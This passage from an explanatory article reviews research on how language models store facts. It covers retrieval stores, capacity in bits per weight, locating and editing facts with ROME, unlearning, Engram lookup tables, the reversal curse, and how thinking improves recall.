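|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.5 | 16.2 | 0.3 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
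| Store of triples | 15.6 | 26.6 | 5.6 | 47.4 | 22.9 |
| Co-LMLM | 31.4 | 46.5 | 21.2 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Co-LMLM with the store off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 0.7 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

A version of Co-LMLM trained on more web text scored 21.7% on SimpleQA, about the same as GPT-4o-mini and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the public leaderboard. That is remarkable for such a small model, but Co-LMLM looked up the answers, while SimpleQA is meant to measure what models can answer from their weights.

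The last row suggests that most, but not all, of the facts left the weights. On biographies, Co-LMLM without its store still did better than the ordinary model, either because it had kept some facts or because it made safer claims. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that some knowledge stays in the weights.

Both teams tested deletion on a benchmark of 200 invented authors by removing the entries for some of them from the store. A statistical test then couldn't distinguish the model's answers from those of a model that had never learned the deleted facts. Deletion didn't harm the model's other abilities, while a method that removes facts by changing the weights did some damage. These results are impressive, but deleting an entry can't remove a fact that also got into the weights.

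The model can retrieve only what is in the store. With only Wikipedia to search, Co-LMLM predicted general web text poorly, but it improved substantially when Feldman and colleagues expanded the store from 240 million entries to 2.2 billion. The model must also search when it needs to, and forcing a search before every answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong text, and very few came from misusing the right text. Nobody has yet reported how well the method works in a model as large as the leading ones.

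### Dividing text between training and the store

Developers can also divide their text between the two uses. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*, trained models with 30 million to 3 billion weights on up to 100 billion tokens of web text and gave them stores of various sizes from the same collection. They described the results on nine sets of questions with the formula

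$$L = P - C\, n^{-\delta} \left(\frac{t}{10}\right)^{-\zeta} \log(1 + \eta r).$$

Here $L$ is the penalty on the correct answer, $n$ the number of weights in billions, $t$ the number of training tokens per weight and $r$ the number of tokens in the store, in billions. $P$ is the penalty without retrieval, which depends on the model's size and training, and the rest of the formula is the reduction from retrieval. The remaining letters are constants estimated for each set of questions. The formula's average error was 6.3% on combinations of model and training size that the team had left out of the fit.

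A positive $\delta$ means that larger models gain less from the same store, and a positive $\zeta$ means that models with more training text per weight do too. Both were positive for seven of the nine sets. On SimpleQA, $\delta$ was 0.81, so a model ten times as large, with ten times the training text, would gain about 15% as much ($10^{-0.81} \approx 0.15$).

Multiple-choice accuracy showed the opposite pattern, with larger and better-trained models gaining more. A retrieved passage can make the right choice more probable while a wrong choice remains the most probable. Which models benefit most from retrieval therefore depends on whether the benefit is measured by probability or accuracy.

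In Singh and colleagues' experiments, a store with one token per weight gave a median of 91% of the largest gain observed. This is hard to reconcile with the nearest-neighbor results, where performance was still improving at about twelve tokens per weight, or with Co-LMLM's need for a larger store. One possible reason is that Singh and colleagues filled their stores with randomly chosen web passages. Most of these would be irrelevant to any particular question, so adding more might rarely supply the missing fact.

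They also built stores from text that the models had already seen in training. For models with at least 728 million weights, these stores produced 72–92% as much gain as stores of new text. Most of the benefit therefore came from making familiar text available again, as with the nearest-neighbor model.

Measured by the penalty, retrieval became an efficient substitute for further training once a model had been trained on about five tokens per weight. Beyond that point, one token in the store could replace several in training, although the total gain shrank as models grew. The largest model in the study was trained on at most about 33 tokens per weight. A small public model that Feldman and colleagues used for comparison was trained on about 11,000 per weight, so the formula may not hold for models in everyday use.

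### What the weights still have to supply

A model with no knowledge of a subject would have trouble using an external store of facts about it. The model has to write a query, judge whether the results are relevant and combine them, and the knowledge in its parameters may help with all three.

In a common search technique, a language model first writes an imaginary passage that answers the question, and the search program then looks for text like it. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, tested this on three collections of claims to be checked against documents. On one of them, ordinary keyword search put 31% of the correct evidence in its top five results. With passages by GPT-4o-mini, this rose to 40.5% for claims where the passage already contained a sentence that the evidence supported, and fell to 23.8% for the others. Across seven models,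 the technique generally helped only when the model had, in effect, already stated the evidence. However, the keyword search figure covers all the claims, and those a model knows nothing about may be harder to search for by any method.

A similarity search always returns something, even if the fact isn't in the store, so the system has to judge the results. *Mixture-of-Memories* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds a filter that estimates whether a retrieved answer is correct. One of the filter's five inputs is the probability that the model, without the store, gives to the answer's first token. If the filter accepts the answer, the system copies it word for word, which is much closer to a database lookup than retrieval-augmented generation is. Otherwise the model answers without the retrieved answer. Using this probability should help the filter reject an entry that belongs to another question,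 but it also counts against a true fact that is newer than the model's weights.

Nearest-neighbor models did badly at combining results. *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning* (Geng, Zhao and Rush, 2024) found that a store helped models with 7 to 8 billion weights on simple tasks such as classifying reviews, but usually made them slightly worse at questions that need reasoning. One question asked for an actor who had starred in *Stargate SG-1* and appeared as a guest in *Twin Peaks*. The search found actors from *Stargate SG-1* without checking whether they had appeared in *Twin Peaks*. Even when the researchers ensured that the retrieved words included the correct answer, Llama 3 8B answered only about half of such two-step questions correctly, up from 25%.

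These failures are partly due to the method, which passes on single words instead of the pages they came from. Claude Opus 4.5's perfect score with tables in its prompt shows that a strong model can combine facts it has only just read, so the weights need to hold the skill of combining facts but not the facts themselves. The reply is stronger for framing queries and judging results, because a model that already knows something about the answer can find it more easily.

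Searching a store also takes time and space, so some researchers are moving retrieved facts back into weights. In *From Lookups to Lessons*, Han, He and colleagues (2026) ran a model with 7 billion weights on retrieved passages in advance and trained an add-on network to reproduce the passages' effect on its predictions, so the finished system doesn't need to search. Its average score on five sets of questions, measured by word overlap with the correct answers, rose from 32.8% to 34.5%. But Lu and colleagues point out that revising a fact in such an add-on means retraining or rebuilding the add-on.

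## How much the weights hold, and where

Han and colleagues' add-on network puts retrieved facts back into weights, which only works if the weights have room for them. Researchers can measure this capacity by training models on data whose information content they know exactly. Locating, changing or deleting a particular fact in the weights has proved much harder.

### Bits per weight

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a pronoun, a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, choosing each at random from a fixed list. With 2 pronouns, 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers, there are $S_0 \approx 2.1 \times 10^{14}$ possible combinations, so specifying one person's facts takes $\log_2 S_0 \approx 47.6$ bits. The program also chose names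 from 160 million possibilities, which adds about 4 bits per person in a set of 10 million people. A set of that size therefore holds about 516 million bits.

The models read each biography in many wordings. Allen-Zhu and Li then measured how well they predicted the facts, ignoring filler such as "received mentorship and guidance from". For $N$ people and a model with $P$ weights, the number of bits stored per weight is

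$$R = \frac{N \log_2 (N_0/e^{p_1}) + N \log_2 (S_0/e^{p_2})}{P},$$

where $N_0$ is the number of possible names, $p_1$ the average penalty on a name and $p_2$ the average penalty on one person's facts. A perfect model has $p_2 = 0$ and gets credit for all 47.6 bits, while one that guesses at random gets none.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored just over 2 bits per weight, whatever their depth or width, and none exceeded 2.3. At 2 bits per weight, storing the 10 million people would take roughly 260 million weights. When each fact appeared only 100 times, the models stored about 1 bit per weight. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 8 after training made almost no difference to capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per weight.

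In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens, picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it held 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and no sequence helped to predict another. The number of bits a trained model has stored about a sequence $x$ is 704 minus the length of the ideal code for $x$ under the model's predictions, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$.

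The total information stored rose as the team added sequences, then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million weights reached its limit at about 25 million bits, the content of some 36,000 sequences. Across model sizes, the limit was about 3.6 bits per weight. Training with 32-bit instead of 16-bit numbers raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so most of the extra precision did not store any information.

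The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes mainly from what each study counts. Allen-Zhu and Li count only facts, but their models also had to use weights to learn English sentences and many ways of wording each fact. Morris and colleagues used random strings, so they count every stored bit. They also repeated their data far more often, though Allen-Zhu and Li thought further training would add little. Neither team ran the other's test on its own models, so this explanation is an inference.

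The figure can also be much lower. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) measured 0.785 bits per weight when they applied the random-data method to small two-layer models that only had to learn a random label for each short input.

### What fits in eight billion weights

Meta's Llama 3 8B has 8 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens. At the higher of the two main estimates, its capacity is

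$$8 \times 10^9 \times 3.6 \text{ bits} = 28.8 \times 10^9 \text{ bits} = 3.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

At four bytes per token, the training text takes up about 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times the capacity of the weights. Morris and colleagues put the text at about 7 terabytes, which is still almost 2,000 times the capacity. Compression would not close the gap. Chinchilla compressed Wikipedia to 8.3% of its size, and at that rate 60 terabytes would become 5.

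The weights therefore can't contain the whole training collection, even compressed. They do contain exact copies of some passages, as extraction experiments have found, and they could also hold a very large store of facts. GPTKB v1.5 has 100 million triples, and 28.8 billion bits would allow 288 bits for each, several times what is needed to store all the facts about one person in Allen-Zhu and Li's data. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that 14 billion bits, the capacity of a model with 7 billion weights at their lower rate, is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined.

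A model trained on the web probably holds much less than that limit. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed seven tokens of junk with every useful one, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge from facts that appeared 100 times. Putting a special token in front of the useful text raised that to half. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that starting each page with its site name, such as wikipedia.org, would have a similar effect.

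Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text. The models memorized individual passages until they ran out of capacity, and they started to improve on text they hadn't seen only when trained on larger collections. One theory is that a model with no room left for separate passages has to store what they have in common. This fits Chiang's point that the best way to compress a million sums is to write a calculator program.

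### Guessing a model's size from what it knows

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, uses the link between weights and facts to estimate the size of models whose makers keep it secret. Li asks each model 1,400 questions of increasing obscurity, such as when an institution was founded, or what field a rarely cited computer scientist works in and the name of one real piece of their work. A model can't reason its way to such answers, so it has to store them to answer reliably. If a museum could have opened in any of 500 years, storing the right one takes about 9 bits.

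Li calibrated the test on 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion weights. Accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of size ($R^2 = 0.91$). The estimates are still rough, since the 90% range runs from about a third to three times the estimated size.

Among 100 open models with known release dates, newer models knew no more of these facts than older ones of the same size. On general benchmarks, though, small models from 2026 match 2023 models ten times their size. Better training can apparently fit more skill into the same number of weights, but not more facts. Because a model may fail to recall a fact its weights hold, or decline to answer, Li treats the estimates for heavily safety-trained models as lower bounds.

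### Keys and values

Capacity measurements treat the weights as a sealed box. To find facts inside it, most researchers start with the feed-forward layers, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the type of network behind these models. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, pointed out that the formula for such a layer looks like a lookup:

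$$\text{FF}(x) = f(x \cdot K^{\top}) \cdot V = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i.$$

Here $x$ is the vector for the current token, each row $k_i$ of the matrix $K$ is a key, and the matching row $v_i$ of $V$ is its value. The function $f$ turns negative numbers into zero. The better $x$ matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to its output.

Geva and colleagues sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They asked graduate students to look for patterns in the 25 passages that best matched each key, and the students found at least one pattern for every key. A key in the sixth layer responded to military text ending in "base" or "bases", and one in the last layer responded to text about television shows. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to particular words, and those in the upper layers to topics. A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories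 Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), takes the same view of these layers.

The values behaved less like records. If a key-value pair worked like a row, the value's most probable word would be the one that followed the key's best-matching passage. In the upper layers, this was true of about 3.5% of pairs, which is thousands of times the chance rate but far below what a lookup would produce. A typical input also activated hundreds of pairs in every layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word wasn't the top word of any single pair. The layer's output is therefore usually a blend of many values rather than a set of matching rows like the result of a database query.

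Facts can also be stored outside the feed-forward layers. Allen-Zhu and Li trained some models without feed-forward layers, and these still reached about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, so the attention layers must have held the facts. When each fact appeared only 100 times, removing the feed-forward layers reduced capacity by at least a third.

### Tracing a fact and overwriting it

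In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) looked for individual facts using causal tracing, which runs the same prompt three times. In the first run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", and the researchers save all its internal vectors. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", and the model usually gets the answer wrong. In the third, they keep the noise but restore one saved vector. If "Seattle" becomes probable again, that vector carried information needed for the answer.

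Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, and restoring one vector in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward layers. They concluded that these layers retrieve facts about a subject when the model reaches the end of the subject's name, and that attention later carries the information to the end of the prompt.

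ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) is meant to change facts stored in a model's weights. It treats $W$, the second matrix of one middle feed-forward layer, as a table that maps a key vector $k$ to a value vector $Wk$. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. A program runs short texts ending in "Space Needle" through the model and averages the layer's internal vectors at the end of the name. The average is the key, $k_*$.
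2. It searches for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a".
3. It replaces $W$ with

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*},$$

where $C$ summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text and helps to limit the disturbance to them.

Multiplying the new matrix by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The values for other keys change in proportion to how much those keys overlap with $k_*$. For example, if keys have two numbers, $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, then the key $(0, 1)$ keeps its old value, but $(0.6, 0.8)$ receives 60% of the change. By contrast, an UPDATE command in a database changes only the rows that meet its condition, however similar the other rows are.

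After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer 99.8% of the time on a test with 10,000 facts. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) reports that ROME's successor, MEMIT, can change up to 10,000 facts in one model.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) found that tracing a fact to a layer did little to predict how well editing that layer would work, although the earlier editing successes had seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right place. The paper tested 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and many of them traced to layers outside the range that editors normally change. If tracing showed where a fact was stored, editing the sixth layer should have worked best for facts that traced there. The correlation between tracing results and editing success was slightly negative in that layer (−0.13) and close to zero in most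 others. ROME succeeded more than 96% of the time in every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

Each layer adds its output to a running total, so a strong enough signal from one layer can probably outweigh a fact from another. If so, a successful edit doesn't show where the old fact was stored, or even that it was removed. Tracing could still be right about where the model uses a fact, but it doesn't identify where to edit it.

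### Consequences that don't follow

If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it should also place it in France. A database join would pick up the change, but edited models often don't. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) tested whether edits reached related facts and found that the main methods often failed. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports high success on the edited facts but substantially lower scores on questions that combine those facts with others. This happened both when the weights were changed and when the new facts were placed in the prompt.

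Thinking models can also return to the old answer as they reason. *CRANE* (2026) describes an image-reasoning model that was edited to name the institution in a photograph of the central library of UNAM, a Mexican university, as Brasenose College, Oxford. The edit scored almost perfectly on a common test that feeds the model the new answer token by token and checks whether it predicts each next token. But when the model wrote freely, it recognized UNAM, rejected the edit in its reasoning and gave the original answer. Scores from this test, including older ones, may therefore overstate how well editing works.

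### Deleting a fact

Researchers call deletion from a trained model unlearning. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) gives the usual definition,

$$\text{Unlearn}(\theta, D_f) \approx A(D \setminus D_f),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the trained weights, $D$ for the training text, $D_f$ for the part to forget and $A$ for the training procedure. The result should match a model trained without $D_f$. Retraining achieves this exactly but is impractical for large models, so most methods adjust the existing weights to do badly on $D_f$ and well on everything else. *LLM Ghostbusters* (2026) warns that going too far can erase neighboring abilities and leave a model that writes gibberish.

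The definition is about removing documents, which makes it similar to a database's DELETE command. Removing one page that names Austin as the capital of Texas would hardly affect a retrained model, because so many other pages also name it. A database likewise keeps returning an answer that other rows support. But people who ask for unlearning often want the answer gone, and a developer can stop the model from giving it by training the model to refuse. *Position* (2026) argues that refusal, suppression and overwriting don't count as unlearning, because none of them is meant to match the retrained model.

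Most current unlearning methods hide knowledge more than they remove it. The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) puts most methods that adjust weights by training in its weakest category, in which the model stops giving the answer to ordinary prompts but an attacker may still extract it with unusual ones. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) reviews research finding that training an "unlearned" model on even a small amount of the forgotten text can quickly restore the rest. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) tested 12 methods on image classifiers and, for most of them, could restore much of the supposedly forgotten information. Language models may differ from image classifiers, but the relearning results suggest that they also retain knowledge after unlearning.

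Deletion worked much better for Zhao, Feldman and their colleagues, who kept facts in an outside store and simply removed the entries.

### A lookup table inside the model

In January 2026, the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University published Engram, a module that adds a real lookup table to a model's weights. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, argue that ordinary models waste computation recognizing fixed phrases. For example, a model may need six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales" from its parts. Engram looks up short phrases directly.

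1. It treats variants of a token, such as "Apple" and "apple", as the same.
2. At each position, it takes the last two tokens and the last three. Such sequences are called n-grams.
3. A hash function, a fixed formula that turns any input into a row number, finds a row for each n-gram in several tables. Different phrases can land on the same row, and using several tables reduces the confusion this causes.
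4. Engram joins the vectors from these rows into one vector, $e$, and computes a key $k = W_K e$ and a value $v = W_V e$.
5. It compares the key with $h$, the model's current vector for that position, which reflects the earlier text. It then adds $\alpha v$ to $h$, after some light processing.

The number $\alpha$ is a gate between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\text{norm}(h) \cdot \text{norm}(k)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

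where norm rescales a vector, $d$ is its length and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into that range. If the retrieved entry doesn't fit the context, the gate nearly closes. It opens most at the end of names and set phrases, such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and runs only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion weights and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 selectable experts instead of 72, which made room for a table of 5.7 billion weights. A third model had a larger Engram table, which brought its total to 39.5 billion weights. The table below shows the three models' scores in percent.

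| Test | No lookup table | Engram | Engram, larger table |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| PopQA (obscure facts) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| BBH (difficult reasoning) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |
| CCPM (classical Chinese poetry) | 79.6 | 87.1 | 87.7 |

The abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but the detailed scores show a gain of 3.0. The 3.4 figure matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the exam.

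The lookup table helped reasoning (up 5.0 points on BBH) much more than recall of obscure facts (up 0.2). Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the table taking over routine work from the early layers, which leaves more of them for reasoning. They found that the vectors in Engram's fifth layer were most similar to those in about the twelfth layer of the model without a table. Greenblatt's and Biran's experiments make this explanation plausible, since their models often ran out of layers or computation before they could combine facts.

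The small gain in recall makes sense if capacity depends on the number of weights. Both models had the same number, so replacing experts with a table shouldn't have made much more room for facts. Li likewise found that the total number of weights is a better predictor of a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge than the number used for each token. PopQA scores rose noticeably only when a larger table increased the total number of weights.

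Each row in Engram's table is a vector for two or three tokens, such as "Princess of Wales", with no separate relation or object, so it isn't a fact in the database sense either. The largest gain in the comparison was on classical Chinese poetry, where knowing set phrases should help a great deal.

Another experiment seems to contradict this. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the table in a trained model, it kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension. They conclude that the table is the main store of the model's parametric knowledge, though they acknowledge that the sudden change could itself disrupt the model. The model had also learned to rely on the table, so switching it off may stop the model from recognizing a name while leaving the facts associated with that name in other layers. The test therefore shows that factual recall depends on the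 table, but not that the table stores the facts.

In *Lngram*, a separate group (Zheng, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller benefit from Engram. In their models with 2 billion weights, it raised the average score on five tests by about 0.8 points. Their own version, which learns its keys from the model's internal vectors instead of using the tokens, raised it by 1.4 points. Some larger models also use lookup tables. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies the Engram layers in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and *NGM* (2026) describes a similar design in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

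An addressable table might make facts easier to change. The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Engram's rows normally change only during training. *EngramEdit* (2026) adds a way to make edits after training. It stores a separate correction for each edited phrase under the exact sequence of tokens, and adds that correction whenever the phrase occurs. The original tables stay unchanged, and edits to two phrases can't overwrite each other even if the phrases share a row.

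This is the closest any of these methods comes to an UPDATE command, and removing the correction should undo the edit. But each correction is stored under a particular wording, not an identifier for the thing itself, so one stored under "river Elbe" wouldn't apply to "Elbe River" unless someone added it there too.

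## Facts that are stored but not recalled

An ordinary language model may produce a fact in response to one prompt but not another, as with a correction in EngramEdit. A wrong answer therefore doesn't show whether the fact is missing from the weights or is stored but wasn't retrieved with that prompt. In a database, by contrast, a user can find the row (Dallas, Texas) by searching either column.

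### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can fail completely at this kind of two-way lookup. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on short statements about invented people, such as one naming Uriah Hawthorne as the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. Thirty facts put the name first, 30 others put the description first, and each appeared in 30 wordings. For facts with the description first, the largest model named the right person 96.7% of the time when given the description, but produced the right description 0.1% of the time when given the name. For facts with the name first, it scored 50% in the trained order and zero in reverse.

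Models trained on statements that put the name before the description assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one when given the description. Adding other facts in both orders to the training data, so that the models could learn that statements are reversible, made no difference. But the models could reverse a statement placed in the prompt, so they were capable of the inference.

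The same team asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named 79% of them. For the pairs it got right, it named the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time, even with ten tries. It identified Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This test is less direct, because the team couldn't see the training text and selected pairs that GPT-4 had already answered correctly in one direction. OpenAI may also have trained GPT-4 to withhold information about private people, though Meta's Llama models, which had no such training, showed the same asymmetry.

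The usual explanation is the direction of training. When a model trains on "A is B", the penalty includes $-\log P(B \mid A)$, but no term rewards predicting A from B. Berglund and colleagues suggest that the update adds information about B to the model's representation of A, but adds nothing about A to its representation of B. *DiffER* (2026) relates this to the key-value account of feed-forward layers, in which keys activate values but not the reverse. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model, training in one direction leaves the weights that would hold the reverse link at zero, so the right answer scores no higher than a wrong one.

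In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained models on each text both forward and backward, keeping names intact, and the models did far better on reversed questions. They attribute the reversal curse's persistence at web scale to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common and most to be rare. Even a very large dataset may include a rare fact in only one order, unlike a famous one.

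### Measuring encoding and recall separately

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish missing facts from inaccessible ones in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* One of their examples is the fact that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A model might be able to say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. An ordinary accuracy score would treat that failure the same as one by a model that had never learned the fact.

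The WikiProfile benchmark has 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, with ten questions for each. Two of the ten test encoding, meaning whether the fact is present in the model's weights. In the first, the model receives the page's text up to the answer and has to continue it. For the Scottish band Love and Money, the passage names three founding members and breaks off at "along with bassist". The correct continuation is Bobby Paterson. In the second, the model receives the same passage followed by a question.

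Four more questions test recall without providing the passage. Two are different wordings of a direct question asking for the bassist, whose name comes later in the source text, and two are different wordings of a reverse question asking for the band. The last four questions are multiple-choice versions of these.

Thirteen models answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. If $c_q$ of the answers to question $q$ are correct and $i_q$ are incorrect, the question's grade is

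$$g(q) = \frac{c_q}{c_q + i_q}.$$

A model encodes a fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for at least one of the two encoding questions. It knows the fact if $g(q) > 0.5$ for all four recall questions. The encoding test never allows thinking, because a model might then work out an answer it hadn't stored. These two measures give five profiles:

- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
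- **Recall with thinking:** it encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** it encodes the fact but doesn't know it even with thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** it doesn't encode the fact but knows it with thinking, perhaps by deduction or a good guess.
- **Encoding failure:** it neither encodes nor knows the fact.

The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for five of the models.

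| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Inference without encoding | Encoding failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 0.8 | 4.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 0.3 | 4.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 0.5 | 23.1 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 85.2 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 25–33% without thinking (the detailed results give 26–34%). In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but couldn't recall directly, and less than 20% of those they didn't encode.

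Part of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. A model counts as encoding a fact if it passes either of two questions, but counts as knowing it only if it passes all four. If a model passed every question 90% of the time, with or without the passage, and its errors were independent, it would encode $1 - 0.1^2 = 99\%$ of facts but know only $0.9^4 \approx 66\%$. Real errors aren't independent. On a fairer comparison, GPT-5 still failed at least one of the two direct questions for 17% of the facts it encoded, about half of the headline figure.

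Calderon and colleagues also conclude that making a model larger improves encoding more than recall. In Google's Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fell from 85% in the smallest model to 23% in the largest, while recall failures rose from 13% to 32%. But the largest model had far more encoded facts that it could fail to recall. The share of encoded facts that the models recalled directly rose from about 6% to 47%, so size improved both encoding and recall.

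### Reversed questions in multiple choice

GPT-5 passed both direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it encoded and both reverse questions for 74%. The table implies that it passed all four for about 65%. So of the facts GPT-5 could recall in the direct order, it could also recall about 78% in reverse, barely above the 74% for all encoded facts.

In multiple choice, nine of the 13 models did better on reverse questions than on direct ones, and the other four did about equally well on both. Calderon and colleagues infer that the models store the link in both directions and that the reversal curse is a failure of recall.

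That inference is too strong, because a list of options lets a model use the forward link. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a band $s$ is the answer, given the club $o$, is

$$P(s \mid o) = \frac{P(o \mid s)\,P(s)}{\sum_{s'} P(o \mid s')\,P(s')}.$$

Everything on the right-hand side runs from band to club, the direction the model learned. For an open question, the sum covers every band. A database with no index on the club column can still scan the whole table, but a model answering immediately can't check every band one by one. With four options, it only has to check which of the four leads to the Boardwalk. Success in multiple choice therefore shows that the weights hold the fact in some form, but not that they hold a link from the Boardwalk to Oasis.

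*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) presents evidence against a shared record for both directions of a fact. The paper studies training methods that reduce the reversal curse by hiding words anywhere in a text and having the model restore them. These methods worked only when training explicitly made the model predict the entity that the reversed question asks for. Even then, the models' internal vectors suggested that the two directions were stored as separate entries.

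### Rare facts and reworded questions

Rare facts were also harder to recall. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-viewed fifth of their Wikipedia pages with facts from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Missing knowledge therefore explains only a small part of this model's errors about obscure subjects, although researchers had usually blamed it for such errors.

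Treating a rare fact as fully stored may still be misleading. Encoding is measured here as yes or no, but a fact could be stored weakly, so that the model produces it after a hundred words of familiar text but not in response to a short question. Training the model better on that fact might then help as much as improving retrieval.

The evidence on whether a question's wording affects recall is mixed. *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba, 2024) expanded the LAMA fill-in test to 4,100 templates for 41 relations, giving about 6.5 million prompts. BERT models gave the same answer to different wordings of the same fact at most 17% of the time. Llama 3 8B reached 40% at best, when given four examples in the same template as the question. By contrast, WikiProfile compared questions close to Wikipedia's phrasing with more conversational versions and found no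 significant effect in any of 104 statistical tests.

These results are compatible. The WikiProfile tests compared overall results for two wordings, which can match even if each wording fails on different facts. The WikiProfile questions were also complete and carefully checked, while the fill-in prompts required a one-word answer, and sometimes more than one answer fit. Newer models do seem much less sensitive to wording than BERT was, but they may still recall a particular fact with one wording and miss it with another.

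### Why thinking helps

Thinking helps models recall even facts that require no multi-step reasoning, such as where Oasis first played. In most of the models trained to think, the correct answers also became more consistent across the eight attempts, which suggests that thinking does more than produce varied guesses, one of which is sometimes right. The Gemma models, which had no such training and were only prompted to reason step by step, became less consistent. Thinking helped most where direct recall was weakest, raising Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. It also reduced GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

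Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons why thinking helps. One is the extra computation. They replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. With this filler, accuracy on a checked version of SimpleQA rose to 26.2%, from 20.6% without thinking. A single repetition helped less than the full length, so the gain didn't come just from switching the model into its thinking mode. On that test, the benefit of filler peaked at around 2,000 tokens and then declined, and it never matched that of real thinking.

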